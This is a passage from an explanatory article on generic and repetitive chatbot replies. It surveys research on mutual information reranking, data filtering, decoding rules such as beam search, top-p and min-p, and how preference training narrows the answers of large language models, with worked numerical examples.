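But shuffled pairs differ from pairs in a conversation, because a random German sentence is unrelated to the English one, while the replies about *Metropolis* all relate to the message. When all the pairs are random, the model can learn nothing from the input, and the best it can do is produce sentences that are likely in general. The experiment therefore tests the effect of unrelated inputs and outputs more directly than the effect of having several good answers to one input.

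With three quarters of its training pairs scrambled, the translation model wrote sentences 92.6% as long as the human ones, while the dialogue model's were only 81.3% as long. Either film dialogue is even more loosely connected than the scrambled data, or something else also shortens the replies. One possibility is the amount of training data, since the translation model had 5.8 million pairs and the dialogue model only 221,000. Wei and colleagues conclude only that the lack of a close match "could be one reason" for short and meaningless replies.

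### How far likelihood training is to blame

*Adversarial Bootstrapping for Dialogue Model Training* (2019) calls likelihood training the primary cause of generic replies. If so, any model trained this way should prefer them. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, checked this on DailyDialog. For every message in the training data, they compared the model's length-corrected scores for "I don't know." and for the actual reply. With standard settings, "I don't know." scored higher for 71.5% of the messages, even though the model had seen the actual replies in training.

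They then searched for better settings, varying the vocabulary size, the learning rate and several methods for reducing overfitting. In the best model, "I don't know." was the top-ranked reply for only 4.7% of the messages. Both models were trained to maximise likelihood on the same conversations, so the objective alone does not explain a strong preference for this phrase.

The tuned model's replies were not much more interesting, however. Crowd workers rated replies to 100 messages on a scale from 1 to 5. Tuning raised the average for coherence from 3.5 to 3.8 and for interestingness from 2.6 to 2.7, while human replies scored 4.6 and 4.0. In direct comparisons, the workers had no clear preference between the two models.

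The test may be easier to pass than it looks. A model can score a training reply highly because it has partly memorised it, which does not help with a new message. On test data the pattern was similar, but the human reply beat the stock phrase less often. The test also covers only one phrase at a time, so a model could rank "I don't know." below the human reply and still rank another stock reply first.

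Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, suggest another cause, over-confidence, meaning that the model puts nearly all its probability on a few words. In the two replies they plotted, the highest probability tended to grow from word to word. They compare this to a snowball, because an early common word makes further common words more likely and the influence of the context fades. Two plots for a single message are weak evidence, but one remedy they propose, label smoothing, was among the settings that helped in the search by Khayrallah and Sedoc. Label smoothing trains the model to leave a little probability on every other word instead of putting all of it on the correct one.

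### The mutual information score

Li and colleagues kept likelihood training but changed the rule for choosing a reply. Likelihood measures only how well a reply follows from the context. They wanted a score that also penalized replies that were likely in any context, so they based it on mutual information, which measures how strongly two things depend on each other.

Let S (for "source") be the context and T (for "target") the reply. For one pair, the mutual information is

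log [p(S, T) / (p(S) × p(T))]

where p(S, T) is the probability of the context and the reply occurring together. Because p(S, T) = p(T|S) × p(S), the term p(S) cancels out, which leaves log p(T|S) − log p(T). Here p(T) is the reply's probability without any context, which an ordinary language model can estimate. Li and colleagues added a weight, λ, to control the penalty for generic replies:

score = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

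When λ is 0, the score is the log-likelihood. As λ increases, the score depends more on how much the context raises the reply's likelihood.

Suppose a stock reply has a likelihood of 0.05 in this context and a probability of 0.02 in general. A specific reply has a likelihood of 0.01, but its general probability is only 0.0005. On likelihood the stock reply wins, five to one. The specific reply wins when

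λ × log(0.02 / 0.0005) > log(0.05 / 0.01)

which means that λ must be greater than log 5 / log 40, or about 0.44.

The score can go wrong if λ is too high. Suppose a third candidate is a garbled string of words with a likelihood of one in a million in this context and a general probability of one in a hundred million. The table shows p(T|S) / p(T)^λ, which ranks the replies in the same order as the logarithms do.

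| λ | Stock reply | Specific reply | Garbled reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 20 | 100 |

The garbled reply scores higher than the specific one once λ exceeds about 0.85. This happens because both of its probabilities are tiny, so a small error in estimating either can make their ratio huge. Li and colleagues expected keeping λ below 1 to prevent this, but their model still sometimes selected ungrammatical replies.

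To solve this, they applied the penalty only to the first few words of a reply and added a term for length. The first words largely determine the rest of a sentence, so penalising a common opening increases variety the most. They had also noticed that the ungrammatical parts tended to come later, especially in long sentences, where the context has less influence.

The second form of the score avoids p(T) altogether. Bayes' theorem links the probability of a reply given a context to the probability of the context given the reply:

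log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T)

Substituting this into the score gives

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

The last term is the same for every candidate reply, so it can be left out without changing their ranking. The rest is a weighted sum of two scores, one for how likely the reply is given the context and one for how easily the context could be guessed from the reply. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford doctoral thesis that develops this work, explains that "I don't know" does badly on the second score because it can answer almost anything.

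In the example, if the context has a probability of 0.001, the stock reply raises it to 0.0025 (2.5 times as likely) and the specific reply raises it to 0.02 (20 times as likely). With λ at 0.5, the specific reply scores higher by the same margin as before.

Li and colleagues estimated p(S|T) with a second model, trained on the same conversations with messages and replies swapped. This model can score only finished replies, so the chatbot first uses beam search to produce a long list of likely replies, and then reranks the list with the combined score. The replies are usually grammatical because they come from the ordinary likelihood model, but the chatbot cannot choose a good reply that is missing from the list.

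### Results on Twitter and in film subtitles

Li and colleagues trained their models on 23 million Twitter exchanges and compared them with two older chatbots that treated replying as translation and had learned from about 50 million examples. Such a system learns which phrases in replies tend to go with which phrases in messages. In an example from *Teaching Machines to Converse*, it might "translate" "sick" as "get better".

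Five human judges compared each pair of replies to 1,000 messages. The last column shows their average preference for mutual information reranking over each of the other systems, as a difference in score, where 0 means no preference.

| System | BLEU (overlap with human replies) | Distinct-2 | Judges' preference for reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam search | 4.31 | .107 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood, most likely word each time | 4.51 | .148 | 0.08 |
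| Mutual information, penalty on p(T) | 4.86 | .175 | not tested |
| Mutual information, reranking by p(S\|T) | 5.22 | .270 | – |
| Translation-based | 3.60 | .351 | 0.29 |
| Translation-based, neural reranking | 4.44 | .358 | 0.28 |

Reranking increased both variety (distinct-2 rose from .107 to .270) and similarity to human replies (BLEU rose from 4.31 to 5.22). The translation-based systems used an even wider range of word pairs but did worst with the judges. Their phrase-by-phrase method can produce incoherent or ungrammatical replies that still contain many different word pairs.

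The judges' preference of 0.11 is modest, and their instructions encouraged it. Li and colleagues told them to choose replies more specific to the conversation over more generic ones, which is what the score is meant to produce. BLEU also favoured specific replies, because the test conversations had been selected partly for relevance and interest, so dull replies would match them poorly. In a separate test without that instruction, the reranked replies averaged 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality. But that test included no other system, so it cannot show whether reranking improved quality.

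Film subtitles were a harder case. Reranking raised distinct-2 from .0136 to .0303, but the penalty on p(T) raised it to .066 and also gave a higher BLEU score. Li and colleagues explain that the likelihood model's candidate lists contained mostly dull replies, so there were few better ones to rerank. The penalty on p(T) applies while the reply is being written, so it can lead the search away from stock phrases.

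The sample replies, picked at random, include both successes and failures. The likelihood model answered "How much time do you have here?" with "I don't know", while the model with the penalty answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." But it also answered "This has nothing to do with him" with "I know him as much."

Later researchers got less consistent results. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues reran both versions on 904,000 Twitter exchanges. Reranking lowered distinct-2 from .177 to .152, and BLEU also fell. On film subtitles, reranking raised distinct-2 from .086 to .122. Jiang and colleagues suspect the reversed model caused the drop on Twitter, because it had to predict two earlier turns by different people from a single reply. Their baseline was also harder to beat because it took the most likely word each time. In Li and colleagues' own results, that change alone had raised distinct-2 from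 .107 to .148.

Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that reranking by p(S|T), the probability of the message given the reply, promotes relevance rather than diversity in a broad sense. It rewards replies that point back to the message. This fits the method's design, which chooses one reply per context and does nothing to make several replies to the same context differ. The method may also favor replies that merely repeat the message, since they make the message very easy to guess.

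### Changing the training

Csaky and colleagues tried to remove the preference for generic replies by deleting generic examples from the training data. For each reply, they computed the entropy of the distribution of messages it had followed, which is 0 bits if the reply always follows the same message. A reply that occurs three times, after three different messages, has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. They removed every pair whose reply had an entropy above 1 bit, about 7% of the DailyDialog pairs.

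The filtered model beat the original on 16 of 17 automatic measures. The exception was distinct-1, which fell from .0290 to .0266, possibly because the replies had grown from 8.6 to 10.9 words on average. Csaky and colleagues did not ask people to rate the replies, but Khayrallah and Sedoc did when they repeated the filtering:

| Training data and settings | Fluency | Coherence | Interestingness |
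|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, standard settings | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Filtered pairs, standard settings | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| All pairs, tuned settings | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered pairs, tuned settings | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Human replies | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Filtering made the replies more interesting but less fluent and coherent, and this trade-off was sharper with tuned settings. After filtering, "I don't know." still scored higher than the human reply for 62.1% of training messages under standard settings.

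A gentler approach keeps all the data but gives common words less weight in training. Jiang and colleagues set each word's weight to 1 minus the ratio of its frequency to that of the most common word, then rescale the weights to average 1. The most common word gets a weight of 0, and a word half as common gets 0.5 before rescaling. They count frequencies in the model's own replies, so the words it overuses lose the most weight.

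On Twitter, this raised distinct-2 from .177 to .242, while BLEU fell slightly, from 8.77 to 8.33. Raters judging relevance, interest and grammar preferred the new replies in 39% of comparisons and the old ones in 22%. The method worked reliably only as a second stage after ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues also used distinct-1 to decide when to stop training, so some of the gain in variety comes from stopping when variety was highest.

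Nakamura, Sudoh and colleagues (2018), in *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation*, likewise gave rare words more weight than common ones. Their model's distinct-1 score on Japanese Twitter replies was comparable to that of the human replies. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) penalises whole replies rather than words. It monitors the model's answers during training and penalises any reply that makes up more than a set share of them, such as 1%. This greatly increased diversity.

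Latent-variable models add randomness to reply generation. In the design by Zhao and colleagues, the model learns a hidden variable that represents what the context leaves open, such as the speaker's intent. For each reply, the program draws a random value of this variable, and the decoder writes text to match. Jiang and de Rijke object that the variety comes from the random draw, and that the underlying model is as prone to dull replies as before.

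Wu and colleagues compared this approach with their own remedy. For each message, they picked random replies from elsewhere in the data and trained the model to score the real reply higher than these by a set margin. Stock replies are common in the data, so they often turn up among the random ones and lose probability. Three annotators then judged ten replies from each model to each of 100 messages. The "generic" column includes other replies that were acceptable but uninformative.

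| Model | Irrelevant or not fluent | Acceptable but generic | Informative | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 52.5% | 20.5% | 27.0% | .285 |
| With mutual information reranking | 51.9% | 19.9% | 28.2% | .312 |
| With a latent variable | 50.8% | 19.2% | 30.0% | .329 |
| With random replies as counterexamples | 48.2% | 15.4% | 36.4% | .358 |

In this comparison, the more varied models also gave more informative replies and fewer bad ones. Wu and colleagues take the small effect of reranking as a sign that the problem comes from training rather than from the search for a reply. But all four models gave unusable replies about half the time. With so many failures, a change that ties replies more closely to their messages can improve both variety and quality. The same change might bring a smaller gain, or a loss, in a chatbot whose replies were already mostly relevant.

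## How the decoding rule moves replies between varied and fluent

A developer can make a chatbot's replies less generic by changing only the decoding rule, without retraining the model. Decoding rules differ mainly in how closely they keep to the most likely words. Replies that keep close to those words are fluent but similar, and they become more varied but contain more mistakes as the rule allows less likely words.

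### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding takes the most likely next word at every step. It can miss the most likely reply, because a likely first word may lead to unlikely continuations. Suppose someone asks "What are you doing tonight?" and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.50 as the first word and "Nothing" 0.25. After "I" the best next word is "am", at 0.30, and after "Nothing" it is "much", at 0.80. Greedy decoding produces "I am", with a probability of 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, although "Nothing much" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20.

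Beam search avoids this by keeping several unfinished replies at once. With a beam size of two, it works as follows:

1. Keep the two most likely first words, "I" and "Nothing".
2. Extend each of them with every word in the vocabulary and multiply the probabilities.
3. Keep the two most likely results, "Nothing much" (0.20) and "I am" (0.15), and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until enough replies have ended, then output the most likely one or pass on the whole list as a candidate pool.

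One strong opening can supply all the surviving replies, so the pool often consists of near copies.

Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018) tested how much the search method matters in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*. They used one trained network with three search methods. One of these, iterative beam search, runs beam search 15 times and bars each run from partial replies that earlier runs explored. Crowd workers held about 50 conversations with each version and rated them from 1 to 4. Some raters were harsher than others, so the researchers estimated each rater's bias and corrected for it.

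| Search | Average log-probability of a reply | Corrected rating | Distinct-2 of candidate pool | Distinct-2 of final replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −9.66 | 2.30 | – | 0.61 |
| Beam | −7.26 | 2.70 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Iterative beam | −5.95 | 2.67 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Human partner | −42.95 | 3.37 | – | 0.85 |

Iterative beam search more than tripled the distinct-2 of the candidate pool, but the final replies were no more varied and the ratings did not improve. Both beam searches chose the final reply by likelihood, and the extra variety disappeared at that step.

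Beam search's lead over greedy decoding is not certain, because the uncertainty ranges of their ratings (±0.27 and ±0.24) overlap. Some of the lead may also come from a rule that only the beam searches used, which rejected any reply that repeated a word sequence. The greedy chatbot could tell a user "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking."

The model also gave human replies a far lower probability than its own replies. Length accounts for part of the gap, but people often write things to which the model gives a low probability.

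### Sampling, temperature and cut-offs

Random sampling draws each word in proportion to its probability, so unlikely words sometimes appear. Developers adjust this with a setting called temperature, T. The model first computes a raw score z, known as a logit, for every word in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(word i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Sampling with temperature T raises each ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures favour the likely words more strongly, approaching greedy decoding as T nears 0, and higher ones even out the probabilities.

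In the example, suppose that four suitable first words share 95% of the probability and that 1,000 unsuitable words share the other 5%.

| First word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 74.1% | 50.0% | 8.0% |
| "Nothing" | 18.5% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| "Working" | 6.7% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| "Homework" | 0.7% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 unsuitable words together | 0.0% | 5.0% | 79.5% |

At a temperature of 2, each unsuitable word is still only one hundredth as likely as "I", but there are so many of them that the program picks one four times out of five. Even at a temperature of 1, a 5% chance of an unsuitable word at each step would put at least one in 40% of ten-word replies.

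Cut-off rules remove this tail before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words and rescales their probabilities. With k = 3, the example leaves "I" at 56%, "Nothing" at 28% and "Working" at 17%. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 it keeps the same three words here, but the size of the set changes with the context. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) use a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, so top-p keeps only that word, while top-k with k = 3 also keeps "sunlight" and "water".

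### Beam search against sampling

Ippolito and colleagues compared these rules on 100 prompts from film dialogue. They used a recurrent neural network, an older design than today's language models, and trained it on film subtitles. Each method produced ten replies per prompt. Three crowd workers judged, yes or no, whether each reply was fluent, adequate as a response and interesting, giving 3,000 judgements per method.

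| Method | Fluency | Adequacy | Interestingness | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | .950 | .621 | .336 | .45 |
| Iterative beam search | .903 | .520 | .335 | .74 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | .550 | .303 | .386 | .87 |
| Sampling, T = 0.7 | .758 | .399 | .388 | .80 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | .745 | .418 | .387 | .80 |
| 100 top-k samples, ten most likely kept | .922 | .548 | .347 | .68 |
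| 100 top-k samples, ten kept after grouping by meaning | .852 | .494 | .372 | .76 |
| Human reply | .795 | .732 | .636 | – |

Plain sampling gave by far the most varied replies, but raters found only 55% of them fluent and 30% adequate. In reply to the line "Look, nobody knows we did it", beam search produced "What do you mean?" and "I don't know what to say", while sampling produced "They're our ships" and "We didn't have a plan I engineered a policy." Raters called beam search's replies fluent more often than the human replies, probably because a line from a film script can read oddly on its own.

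Sampling 100 replies and keeping the ten most likely was between the extremes. Compared with drawing ten top-k samples, it raised fluency from .745 to .922 and adequacy from .418 to .548, but lowered distinct-2 from .80 to .68. The method in the second-to-last row groups the 100 replies by meaning, discards groups of one or two, and takes likely replies from the rest. It kept more variety but gave up some of the gain in fluency. Ippolito and colleagues recommend drawing the extra candidates by sampling, because a beam search that keeps 100 replies is slow.

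They had expected more varied replies to be more interesting but concluded otherwise. Sampling scored slightly higher than beam search for interestingness, at .39 against .34. But iterative beam search raised distinct-2 from .45 to .74 without changing interestingness, and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 added only variety. No method came near the .636 that human replies scored.

The experiment leaves some doubt about how similar methods rank. The researchers ran the beam search variants with the settings that earlier papers had found best, and they caution that those settings may explain some of the differences.

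### The likelihood trap

If likelier replies are more fluent, the most likely reply should be the best. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-2 the first 20 words of a text and collected continuations of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then asked 146 crowd workers to rate 100 continuations with widely differing likelihoods.

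Quality rose with likelihood up to a log-probability of about −58 and then fell. For 30 tokens, that is an average probability of about 0.14 per token. Zhang and colleagues call this fall the likelihood trap. In one of their examples, about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 discussed the team sensibly, while one at −14 repeated the opening sentence.

Fewer than 0.5% of the model's random samples lay beyond the turning point, whereas beam search is designed to find such high-likelihood text. This helps explain why drawing samples first and then keeping the most likely ones, as Meena does, works better than might be expected. Most of the samples fall below the turning point, where likelihood is a fair guide to quality.

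The same project compared temperature, top-k and top-p at five settings each. Earlier studies had compared one setting of one rule with one setting of another, which can make a cautious rule look good simply because it is cautious. Zhang and colleagues instead measured the entropy of each rule's output, which is higher when the rule spreads its choices over more possible texts, and compared quality at equal entropy. They write the aim of decoding as

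goal = quality + λ × entropy

where λ is the value that a task places on diversity. They expect λ to be high for open-domain conversation and low for translation.

Top-p, top-k and temperature sampling produced text of about the same quality at high and medium entropy. At low entropy, top-p did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. So for a chatbot that needs variety, the choice of rule mattered much less than the choice of setting. The tests used continuations of existing text, not dialogue, and raters agreed with one another only slightly.

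Zhang and colleagues also built a decoder to avoid the likelihood trap. It sampled whole continuations, discarded those with a likelihood beyond the turning point, and favoured the more likely of the rest. Raters liked its output less than that of any other method at the same entropy. One reason is that the turning point probably varies with the prompt, and for some prompts the fixed limit removed almost half the samples.

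### Forcing longer replies

Setting a minimum reply length can also improve beam search. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) of Facebook found that their chatbot's replies averaged 9.5 tokens under beam search, compared with 18 for people chatting with each other. They enforced a minimum by blocking the end-of-reply marker until the reply had reached a certain number of tokens.

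The researchers chose the minimum reply length by having versions of the chatbot talk to themselves and asking crowd workers which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. Against beam search with no minimum, a minimum of 5 tokens won 52% of comparisons, 10 tokens won 68%, 20 tokens won 83% and 40 tokens won 82%. With the 20-token minimum, beam search roughly tied with top-k sampling (50% each) and with Meena's method of ranking samples (48% to 52%).

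The effect was as large when people chatted with the bot. Judges comparing it with Meena were evenly split when it used ordinary beam search, but chose it 75% of the time when its replies had to meet the minimum length. Against conversations between two people, the minimum length raised its share of judges' choices from 21% to 49%.

Longer replies did not remove the stock phrases. In 100 conversations with the improved chatbot, "Do you have" occurred 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human utterances. Roller and colleagues point out that each judge saw only short, separate conversations, in which such repetition is hard to notice. The replies averaged 21.3 tokens, so the chatbot often stopped as soon as the minimum-length rule allowed. Judges evidently valued detail, and the experiment raised their ratings by adding it, though the chatbot's wording changed little.

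### Newer cut-off rules

Top-p works less well at high temperatures. In the example with 1,000 unsuitable words, a temperature of 2 leaves the four suitable words with only 20% of the probability. To reach 90%, top-p has to include about 875 of the unsuitable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p sampling to prevent this. It keeps a word only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the top word's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff in the example is 0.8%, so all four suitable words pass and the unsuitable ones, at 0.08% each, do not. At a temperature of 4 or higher, the unsuitable words would pass too. In the rainbow sentence, a temperature of 3 lowers the probability of "light" from 98.3% to 34.4%. Top-p then raises it to 38.2% and keeps "water" and many other words, whereas min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight", at 19.1%.

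Nguyen and colleagues asked people to rate short sets of stories by Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 1 to 10. They reported that min-p consistently beat top-p on both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) disputed this in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* after reanalysing the data. Nguyen and colleagues had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total, and had run a single statistical test on all the settings together, including one where top-p used p = 0.1, which allows almost no variety. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests on the high-diversity settings, and min-p was significantly better in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

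That one case was quality at a temperature of 3, where every rule did worse than at 1. As the temperature rose from 1 to 3, min-p's quality score fell from 8.02 to 7.57 and its diversity score from 7.74 to 7.66, so people saw lower quality and no extra variety. Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 scored 7.96 for quality and 7.66 for diversity, about as good as min-p at its best.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested four sampling rules on school mathematics problems, using nine models of various families and sizes, each before and after instruction training. When every rule had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p matched the others. The researchers think all sampling rules probably perform about the same with equal tuning, but say this needs more research.

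Newer rules compute the cut-off from the logits instead of the probabilities. Top-nσ keeps words whose logit lies within a set number of standard deviations of the highest one. Min-k, which Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Min-k Sampling*, sorts the logits and cuts at the steepest drop near the top. Changing the temperature doesn't change which words either rule keeps. Ding and colleagues had a language model compare the creative writing Llama 3 8B produced under each rule with Llama's own greedy output.

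| Rule | Wins against greedy, T = 1 | Wins against greedy, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 20 | 50.8% | 1.4% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 49.6% | 0.0% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 53.4% | 51.6% |
| Top-nσ | 52.4% | 51.4% |
| Min-k | 58.6% | 53.6% |

With 500 prompts, chance can move these figures by about four points, so at a temperature of 1 only min-k clearly beat greedy decoding. Four people compared min-k with top-nσ on 200 pairs of texts and preferred min-k 75 times and top-nσ 67 times, which is not a significant difference.

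The collapse of top-p at a temperature of 3 also depends on the order of the steps. The program applied the temperature first, which evened out the probabilities and led top-p to let in more words. If the program applied top-p first, top-p would keep the same words at every temperature too. Some of the newer rules' advantage may therefore come from the order of the steps.

The model judge is not entirely reliable either. In a separate test on mathematics problems, it classed nearly all text sampled with min-p as noise at temperatures of 2 and above. Yet at a temperature of 2, the model using min-p answered most problems in that benchmark correctly.

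### Whether the trade-off has eased

In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) plotted accuracy against diversity for top-k, top-p, min-p and other rules, using Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. The rules followed much the same curve, and none was clearly better. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-2 and with the reanalysis of min-p. Over five years and several generations of models, new sampling rules have mostly offered other ways to balance quality and diversity without improving the tradeoff between them.

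Troshin and colleagues improved the trade-off between accuracy and diversity by adding information from outside the probabilities. They trained a small classifier to recognise the places in a solution where a random word is likely to make the answer wrong, such as the result of a sum. The program decodes greedily there and samples everywhere else. This kept more accuracy at the same diversity, especially at high temperatures. But training the classifier requires problems with answers that a program can check, and small talk has no such answers.

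At ordinary temperatures, sampling now seems to reduce quality much less than it did in 2019. With top-p at a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B's outputs won about half their comparisons with its greedy output, whereas plain sampling had cut the fluency of Ippolito and colleagues' chatbot from .950 to .550. The tasks and judges differ, and top-p removes the unlikely words that plain sampling allows, but the gap is large enough that better models probably explain part of it too.

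Quality still falls steeply at higher temperatures. *Top-H Decoding* (2025), which introduces a rule that limits the entropy of word choices, reports that top-p's win rate on creative writing falls 34% as the temperature rises from 1 to 2. The small loss of quality at a temperature of 1 may also mean that sampling changes replies little there. According to *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), training a model to follow human preferences narrows its range of plausible next words so much that raising the temperature is unlikely to restore diversity without a severe loss of quality.

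## How preference training narrows the replies of large language models

Developers make today's chatbots by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training it further towards replies that people prefer. This preference training discourages generic replies such as "I don't know", which people seldom rate highly. It also appears to concentrate probability on one familiar kind of good answer, so a chatbot often gives nearly the same reply each time someone makes the same request. These replies suit the request but have low candidate diversity.

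### How a reward changes the probabilities

In the most common method, people read two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices, which can then score any reply. Next, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of replies that score well. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues write the usual goal as

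goal = average reward − β × (distance from the base model)

The distance measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the base model's. Including it discourages the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, and β sets how strongly. A simple formula gives the probabilities that best meet this goal:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

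Suppose someone asks for a joke about coffee. The base model gives "I don't know any" a probability of 40% and three jokes 30%, 20% and 10%. The reward model scores the stock reply 0 and each joke 3, and β is 1. Each joke's weight then grows by a factor of e³, or about 20. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the stock reply has 3% and the jokes have 48%, 32% and 16%.

The three jokes are still in the ratio 3:2:1, however. Preference training narrows the choice among good replies only when their rewards differ, but small differences can be enough because they enter the formula as an exponent. With β at 0.1, if one joke scores 0.2 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e², or about 7.

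Jiang and colleagues tested how reward models score replies that people consider about equally good. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests and compared the averages with the scores of six leading reward models. Agreement dropped substantially when they looked only at replies of similar quality. They argue that reward models give different scores to equally good replies, and that training then teaches a language model to overvalue one of them. Part of the drop is expected, though, because any imperfect score tracks small differences less well than large ones.

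### Raters' taste for familiar answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these differences in reward follow a pattern. They cite psychological research in which people like text better when it is familiar and easy to process, and they suggest that raters therefore favour typical replies. They call this typicality bias and model it as

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

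where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula above gives

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the share of whichever good reply was already the most likely. With α at 0.5, the three equally good jokes would divide their probability as follows:

| Joke | No bias (γ = 1) | β = 1 (γ = 1.5) | β = 0.1 (γ = 6) |
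|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 58% | 92% |
| Second | 33% | 31% | 8% |
| Third | 17% | 11% | 0.1% |

The bias acts like a lower sampling temperature applied to whole replies. When several answers are equally good, it favours the most common one.

To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The reply with the higher likelihood under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating, with an α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. A reply much more typical than its partner was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the two than a reply much less typical than its partner.

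This is good evidence that raters reward something that correlates with typicality. But equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, so the more typical reply may sometimes have been the better one. The estimate also uses likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the likelihood of the whole reply. The measured α therefore does not show how large γ is in a real chatbot.

### The same answers from different models

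For the Artificial Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and ran 100 of them on more than 70 models. They found that individual models repeated themselves and that replies from different companies' models overlapped a good deal.

Researchers plotted 50 replies from each of 25 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time", arranging them by meaning. The 1,250 replies formed two groups, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Over all the requests, the average similarity between two models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers also picked out the 50 most similar replies to each request, which came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinct style, all 50 would come from one model.

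Different models sometimes used identical phrases. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models also gave the same motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. As with repetition within one model, the shared subject probably explains part of the similarity scores. It explains the identical phrases less well, because describing iPhone cases does not require the word "elevate".

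Raising the temperature helped only a little. In the original test, which used top-p sampling at a temperature of 1, 79% of cases had an average similarity above 0.8. When the researchers switched to min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, that share fell to 61.2%, but 81% of cases were still above 0.7.

The study does not establish that preference training caused the sameness, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions. They list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination as possible causes. Companies may train on much of the same web text or on text generated by other companies' models. They may also employ raters with similar tastes, which would lead separate reward models to give high scores to the same answers.

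### Answers that a model knows but seldom gives

A chatbot might repeat itself because it can produce few answers or because it usually gives only a few of those it can produce. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish these cases by defining accessible diversity as the range of valid answers a model gives to ordinary requests, and latent diversity as the range it can give under persistent questioning.

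They tested ten models on 36 requests about well-known people, such as "Write a short story about a well-known chemist". The requests covered six professions and six formats, including a poem, a biography and just a name. A language model extracted the name from each answer, and the researchers checked the names against Wikipedia lists, with a language model judging any name that was not on them. They compared four ways of getting ten answers:

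| Method | Different valid names among ten answers | Different valid names per model, all 36 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate conversations with the same request | 2.9 | 54 |
| One conversation, asking "Can you suggest a different person?" each time | 8.2 | 136 |
| Separate conversations, each listing the names to avoid | 7.8 | 130 |
| One request for ten different responses | not given | 107 |

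Ordinary sampling produced very few different names. A model that chose evenly among 100 people would give between nine and ten different names in ten tries. Llama 4, an open model from Meta, named Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its articles about a well-known physicist. Google's Gemini 3 averaged only 1.9 names in ten ordinary samples, the lowest of the ten models. When the researchers kept excluding earlier names for 100 rounds, it averaged 88. For these requests, Gemini 3's narrow range came from the answers it gave by default, not from a lack of knowledge.

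Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 changed the wording of Gemini 3's replies but barely changed the number of different names it used. For a story about a chemist, the model still chose Antoine Lavoisier at the higher temperature, but gave the story a different title and opening.

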